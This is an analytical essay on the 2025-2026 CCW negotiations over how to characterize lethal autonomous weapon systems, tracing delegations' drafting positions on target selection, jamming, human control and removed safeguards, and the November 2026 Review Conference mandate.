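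### The person operating the system

The December 2025 draft referred to a "human operator", while the adopted text refers to "a human being operating the system". The United States asked for "human being" because "human" is generally an adjective, and nobody objected. The adopted text also omits the phrase "in the execution of these tasks", so it is less precise about the kind of intervention it means. A person who flies a drone to the search area, for example, has intervened in its flight but not in the choice of target. But the drone can still choose a target without that person, so the change probably matters little.

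The exclusion in subparagraph 25A depends on "the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack", who may never touch the controls. A missile can therefore fall outside the characterization because a planner chose its target, such as a bridge, from a map, whether or not the missile has an operator or a link in flight.

### Capability or design

Israel wanted to replace "can" with "is designed to", arguing that definitions of weapons usually depend on design and that CCW protocols already use similar language. India also preferred "designed to" but did not insist. China proposed covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It worried that a device for lighting up a battlefield would count as lethal because it might fall on someone.

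The Chair resisted, noting that armies often use weapons for purposes their designers never planned. He cited the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks. Norway added that intention is hard to prove and that most weapons are designed to have a physical effect, which their users may direct at people or objects. Ireland called "designed to" a loophole.

On 31 August, the Chair dropped the word "can" and wrote "that operate together to identify". Ireland warned that the new wording could imply a test of design and intent. Britain, Russia, Pakistan and the United States also asked for "can" to return. Israel and Greece preferred "to", and Israel explained the next morning that it ties the components more clearly to the functions (United Nations (2026)). The adopted text uses "is capable of", which makes capability the test.

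For a jammed drone, the choice matters most in case C. The makers can no longer rely on saying that they never meant the tracker to change targets, because an inspector would only need to make it do so once.

### What "lethal" adds

The Group's mandate covers *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, but IHL has no general category of lethal weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recorded that the Chair's draft in September 2025 defined lethal as "the capacity to cause death to a person". The draft added that a weapon still counted if someone used it only to injure people or damage objects. The definition of "lethal" was later dropped, but the point about non-fatal uses remained as subparagraph B.

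In the last week, Russia, India, Israel, South Korea and the United States wanted lethality in the main sentence as well. Russia first proposed "causing death to a person". Norway objected that nobody could then tell whether a weapon was a LAWS until someone had fired it and seen the result. The Chair proposed "with lethal force", which Panama, Cuba and Austria opposed because IHL does not define the term and it seemed to contradict subparagraph B. Switzerland suggested "with force", and Brazil suggested "physical force".

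The adopted words, "in a way that results in loss of life", are closer to Russia's second suggestion, "with lethal consequences". They describe a result, which the Chair had earlier argued against, but they follow the words "is capable of". According to the United Nations transcript, he confirmed on 4 September that "is capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement. A weapon therefore qualifies if it could kill someone in this way. The munition in case E attacks radars, but that does not exclude it, because its warhead can kill the crew.

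### What subparagraph 25A includes and excludes

In the December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS, subparagraph A was a single sentence. It did not exclude a system just because a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". The June 2026 draft broadened this, so that a system would still count as a LAWS if a human being designed, programmed or otherwise determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof".

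The June draft also excluded a system from the characterization when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" that it will engage. France said it supported this approach because the text does not apply if a human does the targeting. Norway called the June version a marked step back, because a weapon that can choose its own targets could now fall outside the characterization whenever someone had chosen a target for it. Norway preferred to include such weapons and decide in the later paragraphs how to treat them.

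China wanted to delete the sentence on potential targets because it might extend the characterization to missiles that people still control to some extent. The Chair warned against separating that sentence from the exclusion, since some delegations had accepted one only because of the other. Israel objected to the wording, because determining "a set of potential targets" sounds much like determining a specific group of targets, yet only the latter excludes a weapon from the characterization. It preferred "a set of characteristics of potential targets", which would have made the difference clearer. If an officer gives a drone a list of six known buildings and lets it pick one, the list is a set of potential targets, but the officer has also determined six specific objects.

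### Whether an operator's judgment goes stale

Brazil accepted the purpose of the exclusion, which was to leave out fire-and-forget weapons. These fly for a short time, so the people who launch them have a fair idea of the circumstances of the strike. But Brazil pointed out that the same words could exclude a loitering munition that searches for one chosen target for hours or days. Ireland added that the operator's assessment of the target degrades as a system operates over more time and space.

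A vehicle driving at 36 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 300 metres after 30 seconds, a circle of about 0.3 square kilometres. After two hours it could be anywhere within 72 kilometres, a circle of more than 16,000 square kilometres. While the link works, an operator can update the assessment by watching the video, and can call off the strike. Once jamming cuts the link, the strike relies only on what the operator knew at that moment, so the objection is strongest for jammed weapons that stay in the air for a long time.

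Brazil proposed that the exclusion should apply only if personnel also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Switzerland, Mexico, Panama and Nigeria supported the proposal. That afternoon the Chair offered a shorter addition, "and the moment of engagement", meant for systems that stay dormant for a long time after someone has set their targets.

Few delegations liked the shorter version. Britain noted that people who use mines, loitering munitions and precision-guided weapons do not determine the exact moment of impact. Singapore said the same of missiles and torpedoes, and India of cruise missiles. Bangladesh worried, conversely, that a commander could satisfy the requirement by setting a broad period and letting the weapon select when to strike within it. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead, and Brazil agreed that circumstances mattered more than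 the precise time. The United States proposed "the timing of the attack".

Türkiye opposed the Chair's addition because it would create a second condition for the exclusion. Personnel would have to determine both the target and the moment of the strike, so a loitering munition that chose when to strike a designated target would no longer be excluded. Pakistan read the addition the same way and welcomed it for that reason. Nigeria and Belgium feared that it would exclude more weapons. The word "and" supports Türkiye and Pakistan's reading, since an extra condition makes an exclusion harder to satisfy.

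Israel gave the main reply to Brazil, arguing that once personnel have determined the specific target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human". That is a good answer if the characterization is meant to establish who chose the target, but a weaker one to Ireland's concern about accountability, because a choice that was lawful at launch may not be lawful two hours later, when the vehicle has parked beside a school. The underlying disagreement between Brazil and Israel was about whether the characterization should depend only on who chose the target or also on what that person could foresee.

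Singapore, India and Japan argued that Brazil's addition was unnecessary because later paragraphs already deal with factors such as duration and area. But those paragraphs apply only to weapons that fit the characterization, so they would not cover a munition that falls under the exclusion. IHL would still apply to it, as France pointed out, but the Group's more detailed measures would not.

Singapore then suggested that personnel should "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack". South Korea supported this as practical. Brazil rejected it because operators could still rely on the exclusion when they had no real idea what the circumstances would be.

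Brazil's addition might also have brought in fewer weapons than the debate implied. A weapon that no longer qualified for the exclusion would still have to meet the main sentence of paragraph 25 to be covered. If a munition can recognise one particular vehicle and attack nothing else, it arguably never selects a target, however long it flies. The addition would have mattered for munitions that can choose among targets but are set to attack only one.

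On 3 September the Chair left paragraph 25 out of the open reading of the revised report because it might still change, according to the United Nations transcript. When he explained the exclusion the next day, he mentioned only targets, not timing or circumstances. This suggests that the addition had been dropped, although delegations met again that evening to finish the report.

### "Specific group of targets" or "group of specific targets"

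The June wording, "the specific target or group of targets", left unclear whether "specific" also applied to the group. In August the Chair proposed "specific target or specific group of targets". The ICRC preferred "group of specific targets" because it feared that the Chair's version could still cover a class such as tanks in general, so that a weapon that chose among all the tanks in an area would escape the characterization. Switzerland gave the example of all tanks in a populated area over an extended period.

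Pakistan explained why this could defeat the whole subparagraph. It said that in practice people determine groups of targets by their characteristics. If such a group counts as specific, a person who sets characteristics has also determined a specific group, and "the second sentence undoes the first". Pakistan's main example was a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area and a long period, much like case E. The exclusion would remove the weapon that had caused most of the concern. Pakistan and Mexico preferred to delete the reference to groups and write "specific target or targets".

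The Chair answered that "group of specific targets" would make each member an individual target, so the word "group" would serve no purpose. That is grammatically correct, but the ICRC wanted each member to be an individual target. The Chair's version lets an officer select a convoy without marking every lorry in it, while the ICRC's version would require the officer to select each lorry.

After talking to the Chair during a break, Norway accepted his wording and explained its interpretation. One enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. A convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group, because its members are together in space and time. Enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group, even if the operator has identified each of them, because the weapon would have to select which of the three to attack,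 and where. This last result looks strange, since the operator knows more about those three people than about each tank in the convoy.

Norway's test works best for a group that stays together. If an operator selects a convoy of six lorries, and the convoy scatters among the traffic in a town after jamming cuts the link, the operator has still determined a specific group. But the drone now has to find the six lorries among similar vehicles, much as in case C. The sentence does not specify whether the group must still exist as a group when the drone strikes.

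### The understandings of 4 September

Before the report was adopted, the Chair read out in formal session "the understandings on which the Group has proceeded". He said that paragraph 25 concerns capability and does not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function. The Group had considered proposals framed in those terms but had not adopted them.

He then addressed the argument about groups by defining a "specific group of targets" as one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". A system is not excluded from the characterization if personnel choose only a category or class "within which the system itself determines which objects to identify, select and engage". This adopts the ICRC's concern without its wording, and it draws the same distinction between a particular formation and a type of target that the US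 directive has drawn since 2023.

The Chair's statement has limited legal weight. The report is not a treaty, and paragraph 25 is only a working characterization that 25C leaves open to change. Türkiye put on record that the elements create no new legal obligations and that the characterization is descriptive. The understandings in the statement were also the Chair's own account, not part of the paragraph's text. However, he gave them in a formal meeting and invited comments, and no delegation disputed them, so they are good evidence of how governments understood the text when they accepted it.

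If states later put the same words in a treaty, lawyers could cite the Chair's statement as drafting history. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, drafting history can confirm what a text means, or help determine it when the wording is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. "Specific group of targets" is ambiguous enough for the statement to matter. A government that didn't want to rely on a Chair's remarks would do better to have the treaty itself exclude classes of target, as the US directive's glossary does.

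### The five cases under paragraph 25

The table shows how the adopted text applies to each case and what would change if personnel also had to determine the circumstances, as Brazil wanted.

| Case | Can the system choose and attack a target alone? | Did personnel determine the target? | Result when only the target counts | Result if circumstances also count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, remote piloting | No | Yes | Outside | Outside |
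| B, tracker cannot switch vehicles | No | Yes | Outside | Outside |
| B, tracker can switch vehicles | Yes | Yes | Outside for this attack | Depends on what the operator could foresee |
| C, drone strikes the marked vehicle | Yes | Yes | Probably outside for this attack | Doubtful |
| C, drone strikes another vehicle | Yes | No | Inside | Inside |
| D, human approves the strike | Yes | Yes | Outside for this attack | Outside for this attack |
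| D, search after jamming | Yes | No | Inside | Inside |
| E, no link from launch | Yes | No | Inside | Inside |

Cases A and E are the simplest. In case A, a pilot selects the target and steers throughout. In case E, people set the characteristics of the emitters, but under 25A that does not exclude the munition from the characterization.

Case C depends on what it means to determine the target "to be engaged by the system". If the drone strikes a different vehicle from the one the operator chose, nobody determined the target it engaged. If it finds the right vehicle again, the exclusion probably applies. But one could argue that once the software accepts the best match, the operator's image serves as a description of a class of targets, and the system chooses within that class. The characterization would then cover case C even when the drone hits the marked vehicle.

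Some defensive guns also seem to fit the characterization. The Phalanx in automatic mode selects among incoming objects that match a profile, and it can kill the crew of an aircraft. Czechia had warned against wording that automatically covered air defences and systems that protect vehicles from missiles. Norway saw no harm in covering them, since they raise no particular concern about human control. They would simply have to meet whatever conditions the later paragraphs set.

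### A search mode that nobody uses

If an army buys drones of the kind in case D and no enemy ever jams them, a human will approve every strike. The drones still meet the main sentence of paragraph 25 from the day they arrive, because they are capable of searching for and attacking a target without a human. The Chair's understanding on capability supports this.

Neither paragraph 25 nor the Chair's statement specifies how close to ready the capability must be. If the search program starts when the link fails, the drone clearly has the capability. If the program is installed but needs a maintenance code to unlock it, the drone probably has it too, because a soldier with the code could switch it on in minutes. If the drone has a suitable camera and computer but no search program, it can't search as it stands. Counting every possible software update would include most modern camera drones, including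 those in case A, and the word "autonomous" would then distinguish little.

### Whether the exclusion attaches to the weapon or the attack

The main sentence of paragraph 25 is about what a system can do, but the exclusion in 25A depends on what people did in "the attack". Read literally, the same drone can fall outside the characterization on Monday, when an officer chooses its target, and inside it on Tuesday, when the officer sends it to search, even though its capabilities have not changed.

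The exclusion makes more sense if it is applied to each attack separately than if it covers only weapons that can never attack anything except a target that personnel have determined. Such weapons cannot select a target by themselves, so they would not meet the main sentence anyway, and the exclusion would exclude almost nothing. Norway's objection also assumed that the exclusion would remove weapons able to select targets by themselves. Czechia likewise wanted attention to the roles of people and machines "in a particular operational context" as well as to the system's technical architecture.

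On this reading, an enemy can change the classification of the attack in case D by jamming the link. The attack falls outside the characterization while the link works and a human approves a particular vehicle, but falls within it if jamming blocks the approval and the drone picks a vehicle itself. The same is true under the French definition of 2016 when it is applied at the moment of attack. But here the army knows before launch that the drone can search, and can plan for that possibility.

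Rules on design, testing and purchase apply before anyone has planned an attack, so there is no chosen target that could trigger the exclusion. An army therefore could not avoid a test of the search mode by promising that officers would always choose the targets. Rules on use would apply to each attack separately. This division would make the text workable, but paragraph 25 does not state it, so a government could still claim that its doctrine of human approval excludes a whole class of drones from the characterization.

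### How much the governments agreed on

Sari calls the formula a mixed success and asks in the subtitle of his analysis whether there was "Consensus Without Agreement". In EJIL: Talk!, he argues that the detailed wording leaves key questions open and that these questions are likely to return in any future negotiations.

The record of the last week largely supports his account. Norway said that the relationship between the two sentences of 25A was not entirely clear, and called this "constructive ambiguity" for later work. Brazil said that remarks by other delegations had increased its concern. Some of those delegations did believe that choosing a target was enough to exclude a weapon, even if nobody could predict the circumstances of the strike. Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes to the report, some of them fundamental.

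But by the end, no delegation disputed the Chair's statement on the central case, that the characterization covers a weapon that chooses its own targets within a class. Earlier French, British and Chinese definitions were so narrow that they excluded nearly all such weapons. The remaining disagreement was mostly about weapons that search for a particular target over a long period, and about networks whose parts change from one attack to the next.

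Subparagraph 25C allows governments to return to these questions. Norway doubted that widening the text would be easy, because "once a ceiling has been set, it is hard to change". It had therefore wanted to start with a broad characterization and narrow it once states knew what the rules would require.

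## Rules on control and switching off, and the November 2026 decision

A weapon that fits the characterization must still meet the requirements in the report's other paragraphs on how people control it and whether they can stop it. An army can meet some of these requirements before launch and others with a clock on board the drone. A few require a person who can still reach the drone by radio.

The set of weapons that must meet these duties seems to have changed on the last evening of the talks. On the afternoon of 4 September, the Chair explained the exclusion in subparagraph 25A without mentioning timing. But the adopted exclusion applies only when the people behind an attack determine both the specific target and the timing, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). The rules on control would then cover a munition that waits for hours to strike one chosen lorry.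 They probably would not cover the drone in case B, because it strikes within a minute of losing its link.

### Which of the December measures need a link

The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS listed five measures that states "should" take to keep human judgement and control over these weapons. One was to operate them under a responsible chain of command, including "assessment of legal obligations by a human". A commander can take responsibility for a flight without contact with the drone. But if the assessment has to cover the particular object the drone is about to hit, a person has to see that object first, which requires a communications link to the drone.

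The draft also called for limits such as the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. None of these limits needs a link, but some withstand jamming better than others. A clock keeps time however strong the jamming is. An area limit works only if the drone can determine its position, which it may not be able to do if the enemy also jams satellite navigation. If a drone navigating without satellites misjudges the wind by 2 metres per second, after ten minutes it is 1.2 kilometres from its calculated position. A separate measure would have confined the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

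Under another measure, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a drone seemed to comply if it had either an abort command or a timer, although only the timer works under jamming. If the draft had said only "and", the munition in case E would have needed a radio to comply. The draft also treated self-destruction and self-deactivation as equally good, but they aren't for people below, because a drone that blows itself up when its time runs out may be over a street.

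The remaining measure was that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. This can be read two ways in case D, where a human has to approve each strike while the link works, but the drone drops that requirement by itself when the link fails. Dropping it could count as a significant change made by the drone, or as a change a human made in advance by approving the search mode. Under the second reading, the measure would stop a drone from adding lorries to a list of tanks but would not stop the search.

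### What the drafts lost, and who removed it

The restriction to military objects disappeared before the final week. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked governments in August to restore it as a limit to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Without that limit, a weapon could also attack things that are lawful targets only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. An operator watching the video might notice the change, but a drone cut off from its operator by jamming would not detect it.

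The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The trigger wording is close to the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC told governments to keep the existing detail on how people should exercise control.

On 3 September the Chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. In a United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The Chair also split one of the control measures in two, saying that some delegations saw its opening words as the most important part.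 This was almost certainly the measure on the chain of command, and the split would have put the human assessment of legal obligations in its own subparagraph.

More safeguards were removed over the following day and a half. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced out several, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) adds that diplomats from the two countries revised the text intensively in the last 15 hours and deleted the words "predictable and reliable". The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had reviewed, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

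Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) gives a longer list of topics the final report no longer mentions: design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. Austria publicly made the same complaint without naming any states. It told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that the outcome was "quite below our expectations", with important paragraphs deleted and changes "brought to the table by a few delegations at last minute", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

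The rule on mission parameters also seems to have been dropped in the last hours. Türkiye still referred to it as paragraph 36D on the afternoon of 4 September, but a week later France told the preparatory committee that the report left out limits on systems changing their own mission parameters. France said the report also left out legal reviews of modified weapons. The United States agreed that the Group had needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications.

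| December 2025 draft | Final report | Does it need a link? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command | Kept | No |
| Human assessment of legal obligations | Apparently removed | Yes, if it covers each target |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Limits on target types, duration, area and scale | No |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a human | Absent, according to France | Only if the mission has to change in flight |
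| Timely deactivation "and/or" a self-acting mechanism | Ability to stop or disable the weapon where feasible | Not if a timer is enough |
| Use restricted to military objects | Removed by July | No |

A duty to review each target that software selects would have ruled out the search in case D and all of case E, because nobody is in contact to do the reviewing. Removing that duty therefore allows weapons that the earlier text might have excluded. The references to predictability and reliability could have protected civilians when an operator could not, because engineers establish both on a test range before the weapon is exposed to jamming.

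According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the ICRC later said that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but did not make it into the final text. The December draft had come close to such a ban by prohibiting the use of LAWS whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL".

### Cases D and E under the final text

Suppose a commander sends the drone in case D along a road where jamming is likely. Before launch, the commander can approve the search mode, choose the types of vehicle, mark the area and set a time limit. A ten-minute search at 25 metres per second, with a camera view 100 metres wide, covers at most 1.5 square kilometres. When the time runs out, the drone can disarm itself and land without a signal. These measures satisfy the duties to keep a responsible chain of command and to limit the operation.

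Only an operator in contact with the weapon can respond to changes after launch. An ambulance may stop beside the tank, the tank's crew may surrender, or the two sides may agree a ceasefire. A timer makes such changes less likely to matter, but it can't respond to them.

Under the final report, as summarised by Nihon Jiji Shimbun, states are expected to be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. This is an advance on 2023, when the Group dropped a similar proposal. But it leaves open whether feasibility is judged when engineers design the drone or at the moment of the strike. An army that wanted to use the search mode in case D would prefer the moment of the strike, because enemy jamming would then make it infeasible to stop the drone and the duty would not apply.

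The weapon in case E has no link to an operator that jamming could cut. Its users choose the emitters, the area and the time limit before launch. A munition like the Harpy could fly 500 kilometres without a time limit, but only about 62 with a limit of 20 minutes. Its makers could add a receiver for an abort command, although the signal would be weakest near the target.

In one respect, case E is easier to reconcile with these duties than case D, because the commander knows at launch that the munition will search and where. In case D, the enemy decides whether the search happens and, unless the drone has a fixed search area, where it begins.

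### How much contact governments think control requires

Before the Group adopted the report, Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, said that references to control and human judgment should not "be read as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. It also understood paragraph 36D to allow autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. On this reading, a jammed drone is still under human control if it searches in the way its commander approved.

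Italy told the preparatory committee that the report recognises human judgment and control "exercised directly or indirectly". This description gives Türkiye's position some support, because setting a time limit before launch is plausibly indirect control.

Türkiye rejected only a requirement for constant contact, which few weapons could meet. Russia went further and told the same committee that states should choose the "specific forms and methods" of control. It called human control an important element in complying with IHL but saw no convincing case for new restrictions. If each government chooses the form of control, one can require drones to break off when jammed while another lets them keep searching for an hour, and neither has grounds to object. Austria warned of this when it described "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

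### Whether a person can judge a strike before the weapon finds a target

Once contact with the weapon ends, nobody can check what it has found. The ICRC therefore holds that people must make the legal judgments before activating it. According to Sari's Lieber Institute article, the ICRC's position is that the attack begins at activation, when the users must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time during the operation. The ICRC wants strict limits on targets, duration, area and situations of use because nobody could honestly give that assurance without them.

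Sari replies that the duty to verify concerns a particular object, and at activation none has been selected yet, so only the weapon can establish what is in front of it. He also finds the ICRC's position inconsistent, because the ICRC insists that attackers keep gathering information during an attack as far as feasible. If the attack begins at activation, a weapon that selects its own targets has to gather and evaluate that information itself. Sari argues that if no machine may do this, every autonomous weapon is unlawful. The ICRC, which would ban only some autonomous weapons, does not accept that conclusion.

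In case E, a commander can meet the ICRC's test in some places. If the commander knows that only enemy air-defence radars will be transmitting in a stretch of desert for the next 20 minutes, every match is a lawful target. Sari is still correct that the munition does the final matching, but the strike's lawfulness depends little on it. Near a town with an airport, the commander could not be sure that every match would be a lawful target, so the strike's lawfulness would depend on the seeker, and the ICRC would say not to launch.

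In Case D, the ICRC's test can work only if activation means launch, because nobody is in contact with the drone to judge anything when the search begins. The commander must then consider everywhere the link might fail. If the drone flies a 20-kilometre route and searches within 1 kilometre of wherever it is jammed, the commander has to be sure about an area of 43 square kilometres. If it instead flies to one fixed circle of the same radius before searching, the area is 3.1 square kilometres. The ICRC's position therefore gives designers a practical reason to fix the search area in advance.

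Sari offers three ways to meet duties that arise after activation. The weapon can return the decision to an operator, make the judgment itself, or break off the attack whenever a strike would raise a legal question it cannot resolve. Jamming rules out the first option, and Sari notes wide agreement that current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. That leaves breaking off. He concedes this would make the weapon much less useful militarily, because it would have to break off even if only civilian property were at risk.

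A weapon can break off an attack to spare a house only if it detects the house. A munition that senses only radar emissions cannot detect a family's home beside the radar. For weapons with such limited sensors, most of the protection for civilians has to come from the limits people set before launch, as the ICRC argues, even though Sari better explains who performs the last check.

The earlier draft included Sari's own conditions for handing that check to a machine. He would allow it only if the operator can anticipate how the system will perform and account afterwards for how it did. He linked these conditions to the requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, words that the final report dropped.

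### What the Review Conference decided

The Group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus on its future work. By then, support for a treaty had grown. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in early September, 70 of them among the convention's 128 parties. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

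The conference opened on 16 November and ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. It never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. But it endorsed the Group's elements and told the Group to produce an instrument by consensus, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's account of the final document. The instrument is to set out how IHL applies to LAWS and how states should implement it. The Group will also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

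| Proposal or decision | What the Group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
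| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding instrument as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states that wanted a protocol within a year answered that states should settle the remaining questions during negotiations rather than debate them again beforehand.

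*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the final night. The proposal for a protocol first became a proposal for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then lost that presumption. At about 2 a.m. the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

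Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty. The talks were closed, so parts of this account rely on what delegates said in the corridors, and the final document does not name the states that objected. But the October votes and the American paper fit this account, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Russia seems to have objected to the final wording, while the United States had argued against a binding result from the start. Türkiye and India were also reluctant. In September, Türkiye had said that the Group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, and India had asked for more time to deliberate.

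The change of verb matters less than the reaction to it suggested. Since the Group works by consensus, Russia could have blocked a treaty even under a mandate to negotiate one. The new mandate also goes beyond the 2023 one, which required only elements of an instrument. But the majority lost an agreed purpose. The mandate does not commit the Group to a binding text or to any prohibition, so states could meet it with a non-binding guide to existing law.

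### Whether the definition can change

Under subparagraph 25C, the characterization can still change after the conference's endorsement. The December version of that clause mentioned "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". The Group had recommended endorsing the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Italy called the characterization broad enough to refine in negotiations.

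Any delegation can propose changes to the text, but making them takes consensus. This gives the current wording only limited protection, because adopting the instrument also takes consensus. A government that wants defensive guns or loitering munitions left out can refuse any instrument that covers them, and one that wants a duty to break off under jamming can refuse any instrument that lacks it. The Group's next session begins on 1 March 2027.
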